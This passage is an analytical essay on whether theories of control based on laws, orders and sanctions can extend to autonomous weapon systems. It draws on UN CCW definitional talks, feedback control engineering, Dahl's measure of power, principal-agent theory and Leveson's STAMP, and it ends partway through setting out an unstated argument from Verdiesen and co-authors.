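# Control of autonomous weapon systems: can power-oriented control extend to nonhuman systems?

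## What an autonomous weapon is, and what it is autonomous from

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without a human operator intervening. States and armed forces control violence mainly through people, who can read laws, obey orders and fear punishment. This raises the question of what controls a weapon that selects its own targets.

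Ilse Verdiesen, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Virginia Dignum write in a paper published online in 2020 that the notion of control as power over others relies on laws, sanctions and political instructions, and does not explicitly include power over nonhuman systems. How serious this difficulty is depends on what people still decide when they use an autonomous weapon and what they leave to it. These people are mainly the operator, who activates or supervises the weapon, and the commander, who decides whether to use it, where, and for what purpose.

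### The definition negotiated in Geneva

States discuss these weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The treaty's members assigned the drafting to a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). In its *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025, the group provisionally agreed to characterise such a system as a "functionally integrated combination" of at least one weapon with other technology, able to identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks.

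The experts added three qualifications. A system still counts if an operator has set the parameters of the target. It also counts if someone uses it only to wreck equipment or injure people, so the word "lethal" doesn't exclude it. Finally, the experts left themselves free to change the wording later or to exclude some types of system.

Much of the trouble was over the verbs. The group dropped "identify" in May 2025, and delegates argued over it for much of the September session, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, a bulletin on the talks from the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. In December the Chair put the word back and replaced "user" with "operator" (*CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*). Where "and" joins the verbs, each extra verb shrinks the class, because a government can point to some human contribution to one of the functions and deny that its weapon qualifies. A US Senate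 bill joins the verbs with "or", which widens the class. Read literally, it would make a homing missile autonomous just because the missile engages its target without further intervention. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Sari, 2026) compares the UN wording with the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 of 2023, under which a system is autonomous if it can select and engage targets by itself after activation, even if an operator can override it.

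The GGE adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, as the Chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, recalled the following week in a session covered by the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcript. A draft circulated on 3 September kept the core of the December wording, including the three verbs and the absence of human intervention. It replaced "functionally integrated" with a plainer description of components "operating together", and added that the system engages the target "with force". UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists this draft separately from the adopted report.

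The larger changes concern what the definition covers. Before the adoption, In den Bosch put on record the group's understanding that the words "is capable of" apply to the whole characterisation, according to an automatic and unofficial United Nations transcript. The purpose a company designed a system for and the system's primary function do not matter; delegations had proposed tests based on each, but the group adopted neither. A weapon sold for supervised use therefore falls within the definition if it can carry out all three tasks alone.

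He also distinguished particular targets from kinds of target. If the personnel who plan, decide on or carry out an attack have themselves determined a "specific group of targets", such as four tanks that an officer has found on a road, then those people have selected the targets. If they name only a category, such as "tanks", and the system determines which objects within it to strike, the system still falls within the definition. Turkey stated for the record that it reads the characterisation as descriptive and open to later revision.

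Even so, Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, disputes the idea, suggested by the three verbs, that either a person or a machine performs the whole of each function. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), he points out that selection in NATO practice has many stages. Political guidance determines which sets of targets may be attacked. Analysts find and describe candidates, others test the intelligence and check that each candidate is a lawful objective, and just before the strike someone confirms that the object in view is the one on the list. People perform several of these stages even for a weapon that everyone would call autonomous. They choose the criteria, build the profile that the weapon compares with what its sensors detect, and set how confident a match must be. Sari would drop "identify" again and ask which tasks people perform before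 activation and which they delegate. That seems the better question for thinking about control, since it makes autonomy a matter of particular tasks.

### The loop, and the duties of those in it

An older vocabulary, which Bonnie Docherty used in a 2012 report for Human Rights Watch, classifies weapons by the human's role. With a human *in the loop*, a person must initiate each attack. With a human *on the loop*, the weapon attacks by itself while a person supervises and can abort or override. With a human *out of the loop*, nobody acts after activation. A weapon that cannot attack without a person's command falls outside the GGE's characterisation. Supervised weapons can fall inside it, because the characterisation depends on what the system can do, and an operator who only watches has not intervened. The terms are useful but coarse, since they specify at what stage a person can act but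 not how much that person can see or how many seconds they have.

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, places three duties on those who attack. *Distinction* requires them to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. *Proportionality* forbids them to attack if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. *Precautions* require them to do everything feasible to spare civilians, including verifying that the target is what they think it is.

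These duties already apply to autonomous weapons, whether or not states conclude a treaty about them. The GGE on LAWS wrote in the December draft that IHL imposes obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". If a munition destroys an ambulance, the person who launched it may have broken the law. According to a November 2026 explainer by the Turkish outlet Anews, that person may not know precisely which target the weapon will strike, or when and where.

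### Autonomy as a relation

"Autonomous" by itself is an incomplete description. Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone, who study artificial agents, proposed the formula *x is autonomous about μ with respect to y*, where *x* is the agent, *μ* is an action, a decision or a goal, and *y* is another party on whom *x* might have depended for *μ*. The same machine may be autonomous for one choice of *μ* and *y* but not for another.

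They also distinguish kinds of autonomy. An agent with *executive* autonomy chooses the means to a goal that someone else has set. An agent with *goal* autonomy has its own goals and adopts those of others only when doing so serves its own. An agent *x* has *social* autonomy to the extent that it can pursue *μ* without other agents' help or permission. A courier who picks her own route has executive autonomy with respect to the dispatcher. If she can turn down the job because it does not suit her, she also has goal autonomy. If she owns the van and does not need anyone else's depot, she has a good deal of social autonomy as well.

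Before launching an ordinary guided missile, a pilot chooses an aircraft as the target. The missile's seeker and control surfaces then steer it to that aircraft. The missile is autonomous from the pilot in steering but not in choosing the target, so it falls outside the GGE's characterisation.

A ship's close-in defence gun, such as the American Phalanx, goes further. Navies have used such radar-guided guns since the 1970s against missiles and aircraft that arrive too fast for a person to approve each shot. In automatic mode, the gun detects an incoming object, checks it against criteria the crew has set, and fires. It is autonomous from the crew in choosing which object to shoot and when. The crew still chooses when to switch it on, and the gun guards only the space around the ship.

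Engineers reached this point by automating one function at a time. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, traces this development in the United States back to SAGE, a continental air-defence network of the late 1950s. SAGE combined radar inputs into tracks and showed operators which defences were within range, and the operators then ordered the engagement. Later the network could send updates to the "shooters" without a person in between. Eventually the US military fielded weapons that automated every function in an engagement. In the formula, *μ* grew while *y* stayed the same.

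The Harpy is an Israeli loitering munition, a flying weapon that searches an area before it attacks, so it can strike far from its operator and long after launch. An operator can launch it without knowing where any target is. It circles, listens for radar emissions, compares each signal with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars, and dives on a match. It is autonomous with respect to the operator about which radar to hit, where and when, and it fits the characterisation because the operator has specified a category of target but no particular radar. If *y* is the enemy's radar crew instead, the Harpy is much less autonomous, because the crew can make it break off its attack by switching off the radar, even though its own side has little influence over it in flight.

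The last case is a small attack drone whose operator marks a vehicle on a video screen, after which jamming cuts the radio link and the drone homes in alone. For those final seconds its flight is autonomous with respect to the operator, and nobody on its own side can call it back, but a person chose the target. On the Chair's reading, the drone belongs with the guided missile as long as it keeps to the marked vehicle. If its software lets it attack a similar vehicle after losing the marked one behind a building, it has the capability that the GGE described. Two drones that look alike may therefore fall on opposite sides of the definition because their code differs. The case also shows that autonomy need not come from a decision to delegate, since the enemy's jamming produced part of it here.

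### Whose goal does the weapon pursue?

Verdiesen and her co-authors claim that even a "fully" autonomous weapon has at most executive autonomy. In all four cases above this looks right. People fix the class of targets, the area and the time, and people decide to launch. When the software picks one of two matching radars, or times a dive, it serves a goal that came from outside. It has no purpose of its own against which to weigh the order, and so it can neither refuse the mission nor defect. Two Dutch government advisory bodies defined autonomous weapons in the same spirit in 2015. For them such a weapon selects and engages targets that match predefined criteria, following a human decision to deploy it, in an attack that nobody can stop once it has begun. (The last condition would exclude the ship's gun, which a crew can switch off.)

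If the claim holds, it removes the common worry that controlling such a weapon is like controlling a disobedient soldier, because the weapon has no will of its own to overcome.

But the claim holds partly because of how people choose to build weapons. France calls a system "autonomous" only if it can change its own rules of operation, particularly its rules for engaging targets, beyond a framework that people have set. Such a weapon would come closer to goal autonomy. States evidently consider something like this possible. In the December draft, the experts asked them to ensure that no system can significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". The request would have little point if weapons could never have more than executive autonomy.

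A harder objection applies even to a weapon that never alters its instructions. The commander has a military and legal goal, such as destroying enemy missile launchers, but no sensor registers whether an object is an enemy missile launcher. Engineers have to translate the goal into something measurable, such as a radar signature, an outline or a heat pattern, and the weapon strikes whatever matches. Sari gives the example of the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb with a recognition mode that learns the characteristics of target types before a strike and compares them with what its camera picks up. He observes in his Lieber Institute post that this mode uses proxy features in place of the legally relevant ones.

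Using a proxy changes nothing as long as it coincides with the goal. But suppose a lorry loaded with steel pipes resembles a launcher closely enough to match the target profile. The commander did not want it hit, and the operator never saw it, but the system has no definition of "launcher" other than the profile, so it classifies the lorry as one. Choosing a means requires an end that is already fixed, whereas here the classifier in effect determines, object by object, what the end includes. On this view, the weapon has gained some influence over the goal, although nobody intended it to.

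Sari's analysis of verification strengthens the point, although he does not draw this conclusion. The duty to verify applies to the particular object under attack. People can establish in advance that mobile launchers are military objectives, but whether a particular object is a launcher can be decided only after the weapon has found it, when the machine matches it to that category. Sari holds that the legal obligation stays with the people who deploy the weapon, though they may delegate part of the work of meeting it.

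A defender of the executive view can answer that the pipe lorry is a plain mistake. A soldier who fires at the wrong lorry has not adopted a new goal, and people selected both the munition's target profile and the level of confidence. This seems correct about where the goal came from, but the comparison with the soldier is weak. He still has the original goal in mind and may notice, at two hundred metres, that he is looking at pipes. A munition that contains only the profile has nothing to check the profile against. So Verdiesen and her co-authors are probably right that people supply the goal, but this gives rather little assurance about what the weapon will hit, which depends on how well the profile fits the vehicles in the area that day.

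### What is known about weapons in use

Nobody seriously disputes that armed forces have weapons with these capabilities. Defensive guns have had them for decades, and Sari treats the Harpy and the SPICE-250 as fielded systems. There is less evidence about their use in particular attacks, especially attacks on people.

The most specific claim of 2026 came in June, when a senior figure in Ukraine's defence industry told *New Scientist* that two years earlier about ten drones with no human oversight had killed "a couple" of Russian soldiers and attacked a tank. A Ukrainian manufacturer said that there was no connection to the drone after launch and no video, and that it attacked everything it found in the area. Later in the year, a fully autonomous Russian weapon was alleged to have killed three people in Ukraine. Neither claim has independent proof. Al Jazeera had reported in May that humans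 remained in control of Ukraine's robotic systems. This seems to conflict with the industry figure's account, but both could be true if the 2024 attack was a trial rather than standard practice.

Campaigners are more confident. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) refers to growing reports that armies are already deploying autonomous weapons on the battlefield. In a joint statement in November with Amnesty International and the coalition Stop Killer Robots, Human Rights Watch (2026) added that there were reports of testing and of integration into forces. These organisations want a treaty, and neither statement identifies a weapon or an attack. The statements are evidence that reports are accumulating, but they do not show whether any particular report is accurate. Anews gives a more cautious summary that is easier to defend. It reports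 that armed forces are building more autonomy into their systems, and that public information does not always establish how far people took part in individual attacks.

This uncertainty is likely to last, because whether a human approved a strike may depend on a software setting that neither the wreckage nor footage taken from the ground would ordinarily reveal. If a drone has no link, even its operator cannot see it select a target, so the attacks with the least human involvement may well leave the poorest record. The GGE's decision to define these weapons by capability helps in part, since an inspector could in principle examine a captured drone and its code to determine what it can do. But establishing what someone did or failed to do on the day of the attack would still require logs and testimony, which armies seldom publish.

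### An invented example

Since real attacks are so poorly documented, an invented one has to supply the numbers. Nothing in it describes an actual weapon.

Suppose a commander wants to destroy enemy missile launchers, and an operator sends a loitering munition to search a 10 km by 10 km square for one hour. The square holds 5 missile launchers and 200 other vehicles, some of them civilian. The munition scans each vehicle exactly once, and its software compares the vehicle with a stored profile and flags it if it matches. The software flags 95% of launchers and wrongly flags 2% of other vehicles.

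| Feature of the invented case | Value |
|---|---|
| Search area | 10 km by 10 km |
| Search time | 1 hour |
| Looks at each vehicle | 1 |
| Missile launchers present | 5 |
| Other vehicles present | 200 |
| Launchers that the munition flags | 95% |
| Other vehicles that it wrongly flags | 2% |

The 95% is the share of launchers that the software flags. The share of flags that are correct is a different figure, because it also depends on how many other vehicles are in the area, which the engineers who tested the software could not have known. The commander chose the square, the hour and the class of target, and the engineers chose the profile and the threshold for a match, but nobody chose the individual vehicles.

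## Control as feedback and control as power over others

A commander who did not choose the individual vehicles may still claim to control the munition, and whether that is true depends on what "control" means. Engineers use the word for feedback control, which means measuring what a system does and correcting it. Political scientists and public lawyers use it for the influence that one person or institution has over another. This is power-oriented control, where Verdiesen and her co-authors find the gap.

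### Measuring and correcting

The central idea in the textbook chapter *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control* is that a controller uses measurements of a system's output to affect the system. Teaching notes from the University of Illinois name the parts. In a heated room, the room is the *plant*, the thing being controlled. The thermometer is the *sensor*, the heater is the *actuator*, and the *control law* is the rule that turns a temperature reading into a heater setting.

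Suppose the goal is 20 degrees Celsius and the thermometer reads 17, so the error is 3 degrees. Under *proportional* control, the heating is a fixed multiple of the error. At 500 watts per degree, the heater runs at 1,500 watts, and it would drop to 500 watts if the room reached 19 degrees. Many household thermostats are cruder and only switch the heating on or off. James Watt's 1788 governor used proportional control to keep a steam engine at a roughly constant speed.

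However, this room will never reach 20 degrees. Stanford's *Feedback control systems* gives a formula for the final temperature of a heated plate that also works for a room: *T* = *T*amb + α(*P* + *D*). *T*amb is the surrounding temperature, *P* is the heater's power, *D* is any disturbance, and α is the number of degrees each watt adds. If it is 5 degrees outside, nothing disturbs the room, and each watt adds 0.01 degrees, then *T* = 5 + 0.01*P*. The control law sets *P* = 500(20 − *T*), and solving the two equations gives *T* = 17.5. The heater then supplies 1,250 watts, just enough to replace the heat that escapes, so the room stays 2.5 degrees below the target.

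This shortfall is typical. According to Caltech, a proportional term counteracts an error but does not by itself force it to zero. Engineers can add an *integral* term, which sums past errors and keeps raising the heat until the error is gone, and a *derivative* term, which uses the rate of change to anticipate the next error.

*Control systems engineering education* (Cheok, Kheir and colleagues, 1996) lists four characteristics of a control system. It is dynamic and has memory, so the room's temperature depends on earlier heating as well as the present setting. It has sensors that show how accurate the control is. It needs stability to work without failing. It also uses dynamic compensation, such as the integral and derivative terms, with which engineers shape the controller's response over time to approach the best performance that the components allow.

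Stability is the least obvious of these. Suppose an air conditioner that can both heat and cool takes one reading an hour and then changes the temperature by a fixed multiple of the error. If the room is 3 degrees too cold, a multiple of 0.5 shrinks the error to 1.5 degrees and then to 0.75. With the same sensor and goal but a multiple of 2.5, the machine adds 7.5 degrees and leaves the room 4.5 degrees too hot. The next correction leaves it 6.75 degrees too cold, and the swings keep growing.

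One feature of this notion that matters for weapons is that the controller may be a person. The textbook chapter calls driving a car *manual* control and a thermostat *automatic* control, and both use feedback. Verdiesen and her co-authors consider the engineering view too mechanical to explain how a person interacts with an intelligent system and remains accountable for it. They seem right about accountability but too quick to dismiss the engineering view of interaction, since engineers have long treated a driver or a pilot as part of the feedback loop.

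The goal also comes from outside the loop. The equations for the room don't depend on who chose 20 degrees or whether that temperature suits the patient lying there, so a loop can reduce its error to zero even when the goal is bad.

### Getting someone to do what they otherwise would not

The standard modern definition of power, from the political scientist Robert Dahl's *The Concept of Power* (1957), is that *A* has power over *B* to the extent that *A* can get *B* to do something that *B* would not do otherwise. Dahl imagines standing on a street corner and "commanding" drivers to keep to the right. They do, but he has no power over them, because they would have done so anyway. A policeman who diverts the traffic down a side street does have power over them.

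He turns this into a measure. Suppose the chance that a student called Jones will read a certain book over the holidays is 0.01, and a polite request from Dahl does not change it. Dahl then threatens to fail him, and the chance rises to 0.99. The amount of Dahl's power is the difference between the two probabilities:

*M* = P(Jones reads, given the threat) − P(Jones reads, given no threat) = 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98.

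When the two probabilities are equal, *M* is zero and *A* has no power over *B*. Dahl distinguishes this amount of power from its *base* (his right to fail Jones), its *means* (the threat) and its *scope* (Jones's holiday reading). He adds that *A*'s action must come before *B*'s response and be connected to it in some way.

Dahl limits his account of power to relations among people, though he grants that in ordinary speech power also covers relations with animals and inanimate objects. He leaves these out because human relations give him enough to study and because the social theory he cares about deals only with people. He never argues that the concept could not extend to them. He also uses "power", "influence" and "control" interchangeably when convenient.

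Max Weber's definition of power is harder to extend to machines than Dahl's. Who Rules America's *Studying Power* quotes Weber as defining power as the chance that people will realise their own will in a social action, even against the resistance of others who take part in it. A heater takes part in no social action and has no will with which to resist. Weber's definition therefore excludes machines by its own terms, whereas Dahl left them out because he had to set a limit somewhere.

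Verdiesen and her co-authors take their account of control from public administration. Koppell (2005), in *Pathologies of Accountability*, studies ICANN, the body that manages the internet's domain names, which ran into trouble because its critics expected different kinds of accountability from it. He distinguishes five meanings of accountability, one of which is controllability. If *X* can induce the behaviour of *Y*, then *X* controls *Y* and *Y* is accountable to *X*. This describes one usage among several and should not be treated as a complete theory of control.

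For their list of instruments, Verdiesen and her co-authors cite Richard Mulgan's *'Accountability'* (2000). Mulgan's own concern was that the word "accountability" had spread too far. Its core sense is being called to account for one's actions, and he noted that writers had extended it to institutions that control officials by quite different means. An order to close a road controls the officials who receive it, but nobody has yet asked them to explain anything. (Mark Bovens, whose definition of accountability most of this literature uses, draws the same line.)

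### Before, during and after

The instruments also differ in when they operate. Colin Scott, in *Accountability in the Regulatory State* (2000), discusses a distinction common among public lawyers, for whom control means involvement before a decision and accountability means oversight after it. He does not find it very helpful, because anyone who can call an official to account already has some control over that official. If he had to redraw the line, he would distinguish *managerial* control, a right to take part beforehand, from *accountability-based* control, which is oversight afterwards, and place both on a single continuum. This is plausible for people, since a soldier who knows that a court may examine his conduct next year may act differently today, and that change in conduct can be the main effect of the court's oversight.

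Verdiesen and her co-authors divide control into three periods, citing Madalina Busuioc's *Autonomy, Accountability and Control* (2007), a conference paper on European Union agencies. *Accountability, Control and Independence*, Busuioc's later article on the same agencies, defines the three periods. *Ex ante* control is the mandate, which sets the agency's powers and the limits within which it may act on its own. In *ongoing* control, the body that delegated the task informally and directly steers what the agency does next, which reduces the discretion the mandate gave it. *Ex post* control is accountability, a process of informing, discussing and evaluating after the agency has acted.

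Her interviews show how much ongoing control can matter. The European Commission has a single vote on most agencies' management boards, but a board member told her that it steers with money, because it can decline to pay for what the board decides. The agency was formally independent but had rather little freedom in practice.

Verdiesen and her co-authors misstate the middle category, ongoing control, when they write that it specifies the goals but not the specific actions an agent must take. In Busuioc's article, those words describe *discretion*, which ongoing control takes away. The error matters for weapons. It would mean that a loitering munition searching for targets on its own for an hour was under ongoing control throughout, merely because someone had specified what to look for. Under Busuioc's definition, it would be under ongoing control only if someone could interfere during that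 hour. Setting a goal and leaving the actions open is closer to executive autonomy.

### How the instruments work on a person

Economists and political scientists explain delegation with the *principal-agent* model, in which a principal, who has the authority, gives a task to an agent. In the version Busuioc describes, the agent's interests do not exactly match the principal's, and the agent usually knows more about what is going on. The agent can therefore pursue private ends at the principal's expense, a problem known as "agency losses".

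A commander posts a sentry at a gate for the night because nobody can stand at every gate. The sentry would like to sleep, and the commander cannot see whether he does. Economists call this *hidden action*. The commander can respond with *monitoring*, by sending an officer to check at irregular hours, and with a *sanction* for any sentry found asleep.

Monitoring is only one of four safeguards that Busuioc takes from the political scientists Roderick Kiewiet and Mathew McCubbins. The others are contract design, the screening and selection of agents, and checks by other institutions. An army uses these three when it writes terms of service, rejects unsuitable recruits and lets outside inspectors look at a unit's records.

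The economic theory of deterrence, which Gary Becker applied to crime in the 1960s, puts the sentry's choice into numbers. Let *g* be what he gains by disobeying, *p* the chance of detection and *F* the penalty. If he weighs gains and losses evenly, he complies when

*g* < *p* × *F*.

Suppose sleep is worth 10 to him, the chance that the officer catches him is 0.2 and the penalty is a loss of 100. The expected penalty is 0.2 × 100 = 20, which is more than 10, so he stays awake. If the officer makes fewer rounds and the chance falls to 0.05, the expected penalty is 5 and he sleeps. With a penalty of 100, he stays awake only if the chance is above 0.1. If the chance remains 0.05, the commander could in theory restore obedience by raising the penalty above 200.

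This calculation depends on how likely the sentry thinks he is to be caught. A hidden camera he does not know about would help to convict him, but it would not keep him awake. A large penalty also has little effect if he expects to die in an attack at dawn.

The condition therefore presupposes an agent who understands the norm, which includes knowing that sleeping is forbidden and that punishment may follow. He must also have something to lose. A table in Grant and Keohane (2016) matches accountability mechanisms in world politics to the losses they impose on those who hold power; in a hierarchy, for example, a subordinate official loses career opportunities. Finally, the agent must be able to change his conduct in light of what he expects, so threatening a sentry who has fainted achieves nothing.

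Many sentries stay awake because they are loyal to the others in the unit or think the order makes sense. Such people can obey an order without being threatened. But the order still has to reach someone who understands it and can act on it, so removing the penalty relaxes only one of the three requirements.

### Five cases

The table applies both notions to five things that people try to control. The last three columns concern what laws, orders and sanctions presuppose.

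| Case | Where feedback operates | Understands a norm | Has something to lose | Can change its conduct to avoid a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Room temperature | No | No | No |
| Guard dog | The handler watches and corrects | No, but learns signals | Yes: food, comfort, approval | Yes, after training |
| Conscript | Officers watch and correct | Yes | Yes: liberty, pay, reputation | Yes |
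| Company | Accounts, audits, inspections | Yes, through its staff | Yes: money, licences | Yes, often slowly |
| Guided missile | Steering towards the target | No | No | No |

Dahl's measure does not by itself exclude machines such as the thermostat. If turning the dial raises the chance that the heating comes on from 0.01 to 0.99, *M* is 0.98, the same as for Jones. But Jones reads the book because he has thought about his grades, while the heating comes on because the dial has closed a circuit. This difference matters a good deal to anyone choosing a means of control, because a threat works on Jones but not on the heating. It may not matter to someone who cares only about the result.

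A guard dog falls between the two. It has something to lose and can learn, so rewards and corrections work on it, though best right after the act. It fits the deterrence condition badly because it cannot compare the pleasure of biting a postman with a penalty that may follow next month. Legislatures that want fewer bites therefore penalize the owner. In this way, power-oriented control reaches a nonhuman agent through a person, who uses training, a muzzle and a chain.

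Control of a conscript is both feedback and power over others. A sergeant who watches a marching column and calls the step is running a feedback loop with people as the plant. But people notice that they are being measured and can adjust their behavior. A sentry who has worked out that the officer comes round at two and at four can sleep from half past two until half past three, and the inspection record will look perfect. Feedback control of people thus has a weakness that the equations for a heated room leave out, since a room doesn't behave differently because it is being measured. The principal-agent model was built to describe this weakness.

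A company cannot be imprisoned, and only its employees can read its licence, but the usual instruments of control work on it reasonably well. British Telecom, which Scott discusses, was a public corporation whose board the minister appointed. After privatisation in 1984, it was accountable to a regulator, OFTEL, for meeting the conditions of its licence. If the company did not consent to a change in those conditions, OFTEL had to refer the proposal to a competition body, whereas changing a thermostat's setting does not require the device's consent. Companies can also weigh penalties against gains more dispassionately than sentries can. If breaking a rule earns 10 million pounds, the fine is 30 million and the chance of detection is 0.2, the expected fine is only 6 million, so the company can expect to profit from breaking the rule.

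A guided missile steers by feedback control and can do so very accurately, but it corrects only errors of direction. If the pilot has mistakenly targeted an airliner, the missile steers just as accurately, and the error it measures reaches zero on impact. The munition that strikes the lorry full of pipes likewise registers no error. To correct a mistaken choice of target, something would have to measure the difference between the vehicle in view and a lawful target.

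Before launch, the pilot's choice largely determines where the missile goes, so *M* is high. After launch, without a data link, the pilot lacks the connection to the missile that Dahl requires, and nothing the pilot does makes any difference. A conscript who has lost his radio is equally out of reach. But unlike the missile, which has only its settings, he remembers his orders and the possibility of a court martial, and he can apply them to a situation that nobody foresaw.

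*What does “Meaningful Human Control” mean?* quotes a definition of control by the philosopher Daniel Dennett that is wide enough for all five cases: *A* controls *B* if *A* can drive *B* into whichever of its normal states *A* wants. The definition applies even if *B* has no fear or understanding. *A* must have intentions about *B*'s state and be able to bring that state about, and the paper cites Deane Baker's point that *A* must also know how. The pilot meets these conditions until launch. Afterwards he may still have the intention and the knowledge, but he has lost the ability.

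### Machines and institutions in one hierarchy

Verdiesen and her co-authors call the power-oriented notion of control "socio-technical". The word has another sense, from safety engineering, that accommodates machines much more easily. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed that sense in her theory STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), most fully in her book *Engineering a Safer World* (2011).

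Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. Each system has *safety constraints*, such as "two aircraft must never come closer than a set distance", and an accident occurs when the people and machines responsible for a constraint fail to enforce it. Engineers had usually explained an accident as a chain of failures, in which a valve sticks, an alarm fails to sound and a tank bursts, but Leveson argues that accidents also happen when every component works as designed.

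These controllers form a hierarchy. Legislatures are at the top, followed by regulators, company managers, the supervisors of daily operations, human operators, automatic controllers and finally the physical process. Each level constrains the one below through statutes, budgets, work instructions or electrical signals, and receives information about how well those constraints are working. Each pair of adjacent levels therefore forms a feedback loop, in which a regulator who reads a company's safety reports has the same kind of role as a thermostat that measures temperature.

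Leveson, following the cybernetician Ross Ashby, gives four conditions for controlling a process. The controller must have a goal, be able to act on the process, be able to observe it, and have a *model* of its present state and how it changes. The model may be as simple as a single number in a thermostat or as elaborate as an airline pilot's picture of the aircraft, the weather and the autopilot. Many accidents happen because the model no longer matches the process, so the controller does something that would have been right if the model were accurate.

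In one of Leveson's main cases, two American F-15 fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq in April 1994, killing all 26 people aboard. An American radar aircraft was supposed to be controlling the airspace. The fighter pilots believed that no friendly aircraft were in the area and mistook the helicopters for Iraqi ones. They and the helicopter crews were using different radio frequencies. Leveson traces the missing information beyond the pilots, up through the radar crew and the separate army and air force commands, whose procedures for coordinating with each other had decayed.

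An autonomous weapon fits easily into this scheme. Parliament and the defence ministry constrain the commander, the commander constrains the operator, the operator sets the parameters, and the software steers the munition and selects targets. The software is both under the operator's control and in control of the munition's steering surfaces. The analyst asks what constraint applies to the software, what enforces it and how anyone would find out if enforcement failed, and can do so without deciding whether software can obey or fear anything.

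The complaint that theories of control have no place for nonhuman systems is true of the public-administration authors but not of Leveson. Scott was writing about British regulation, Busuioc about European agencies and Koppell about an internet body, so they had no reason to explain how a ministry controls a machine. The omission is in the literature that Verdiesen and her co-authors chose for this part of their argument, and a neighbouring discipline had largely dealt with it before they wrote.

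Leveson does not cover everything the public-administration writers were after. In her diagrams, a statute and a voltage are both control actions. This helps in finding a missing constraint, but it doesn't explain why a person obeys the statute, or why a company might meet its licence conditions on paper and break them in practice. Her theory extends beyond the diagrams, and she writes at length about managers' incentives and about safety cultures that decay under pressure to cut costs. Still, the principal-agent model gives a more precise account of agents who hide what they do.

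The two approaches also differ in purpose. Leveson wants to prevent accidents, and she argues that searching for someone to blame makes it harder to understand why they happen. A court or a parliamentary inquiry has to establish who owed an explanation, to whom, and whether it was good enough. Knowing that a control loop lacked feedback helps such an inquiry but does not settle who should answer for the missing feedback. Verdiesen and her co-authors add a governance perspective, which concerns the institutions that supervise conduct, to address this remaining question.

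The theory also requires someone to specify which losses are unacceptable. This is fairly easy for a chemical plant, because almost everyone agrees that the tank should not burst. It is harder for a weapon, which is meant to destroy things and whose sensors the enemy will try to deceive. IHL supplies some of the constraints, but the problem with proxies recurs when engineers try to build those constraints into a munition.

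Under Leveson's conditions, an operator does not control a drone that flies on after jamming has cut its radio. The operator still has a goal and perhaps an outdated model of the drone, but can neither observe it nor act on it. A diagram of the control hierarchy at that moment has to leave out both arrows between operator and drone, even if a complete diagram of the design would show both. Engineers can restore the link with a radio that resists jamming, or they can make the drone break off its attack whenever the link fails.

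## Whether power over people extends to a weapon

A radio that resists jamming and software that breaks off the attack would both give someone some control over the drone, but neither is a law, an order or a threat. Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum touch on this difference when they write that power-oriented control "does not explicitly include" mechanisms of power over nonhuman intelligent systems. They claim only that the public administration writers they cite did not spell out such mechanisms, and they leave open whether any exist.

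They offer no argument for the remark, yet they soon rely on a stronger claim, that traditional notions of control were insufficient for autonomous weapons. They say this is why diplomats took up "meaningful human control", the requirement that humans keep enough control over a weapon to be responsible for what it does. But a theory can be sufficient for things it never mentions, just as a statute against theft covers telephones without listing them. To show that power-oriented control is insufficient, someone has to explain why its instruments fail on a weapon.

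In the same passage, Verdiesen and her co-authors write that an agent may be a human or a technological system, and that influence over agents includes control of the technology involved. This is in tension with their statement a few lines later that this kind of control concerns the relation between human agents. Perhaps they mean that a machine can exercise power without being subject to it, as a speed camera does when it changes how people drive. But that would not explain why they include control of the technology.

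The word "mechanisms" suggests a better reading. The definition of power covers any agent that influences another, but people devised the listed instruments for use on other people. A machine can therefore fall under the definition even if none of those instruments work on it.

### A gap in theory and a gap in practice

The remark can mean either that nobody has explained what power over a machine consists in, or that no instrument acts on the weapon during an attack. The first is a gap in theory and the second a gap in practice, and either can exist without the other. The crew of a ship's defence gun can switch it off during an engagement even if no theory explains their power over it, and a better theory would not help the operator control a jammed drone.

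Dahl's measure of power makes the difference visible. Suppose the loitering munition in the invented example would spare a certain launcher with a probability of only 0.05. In mid-flight the commander learns that the launcher is standing beside a school, and he orders the attack on it to stop. The munition has no receiver, so the probability remains 0.05, and the order gives him a power of

*M* = 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.

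Now suppose engineers had fitted a receiver that lets the operator load a no-strike zone, and that loading it raises the probability to 0.99. Then *M* = 0.99 − 0.05 = 0.94. The zone has the same content as the order, but it works by changing a value in the software and would work even on a machine that understood nothing.

The theory already has a definition that fits a munition, but it lacks an account of the means of control. In this case, whether there is a gap in practice depends on whether the munition has a receiver.

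### The argument, premise by premise

The argument that Verdiesen and her co-authors leave unstated might run as follows:

1. Laws, orders and sanctions work through an addressee who can understand them and has something at stake.
2. An autonomous weapon is not such an addressee.
3. During the attack, the weapon selects the means, including the particular object that it strikes.
4. Therefore these instruments do not act on the weapon at the point where it selects.

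Premise 1, that the instruments need an addressee, has good support. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), a proposal by four legal scholars, says that the modern legal system "always aims its commands at human beings". Some apparent exceptions fit this rule. When a court hears a case against a thing, such as a ship, it decides what people may do with it. Laws that protect animals impose duties on humans, and in 2014 a New York appeals court held that chimpanzees cannot bear legal duties.

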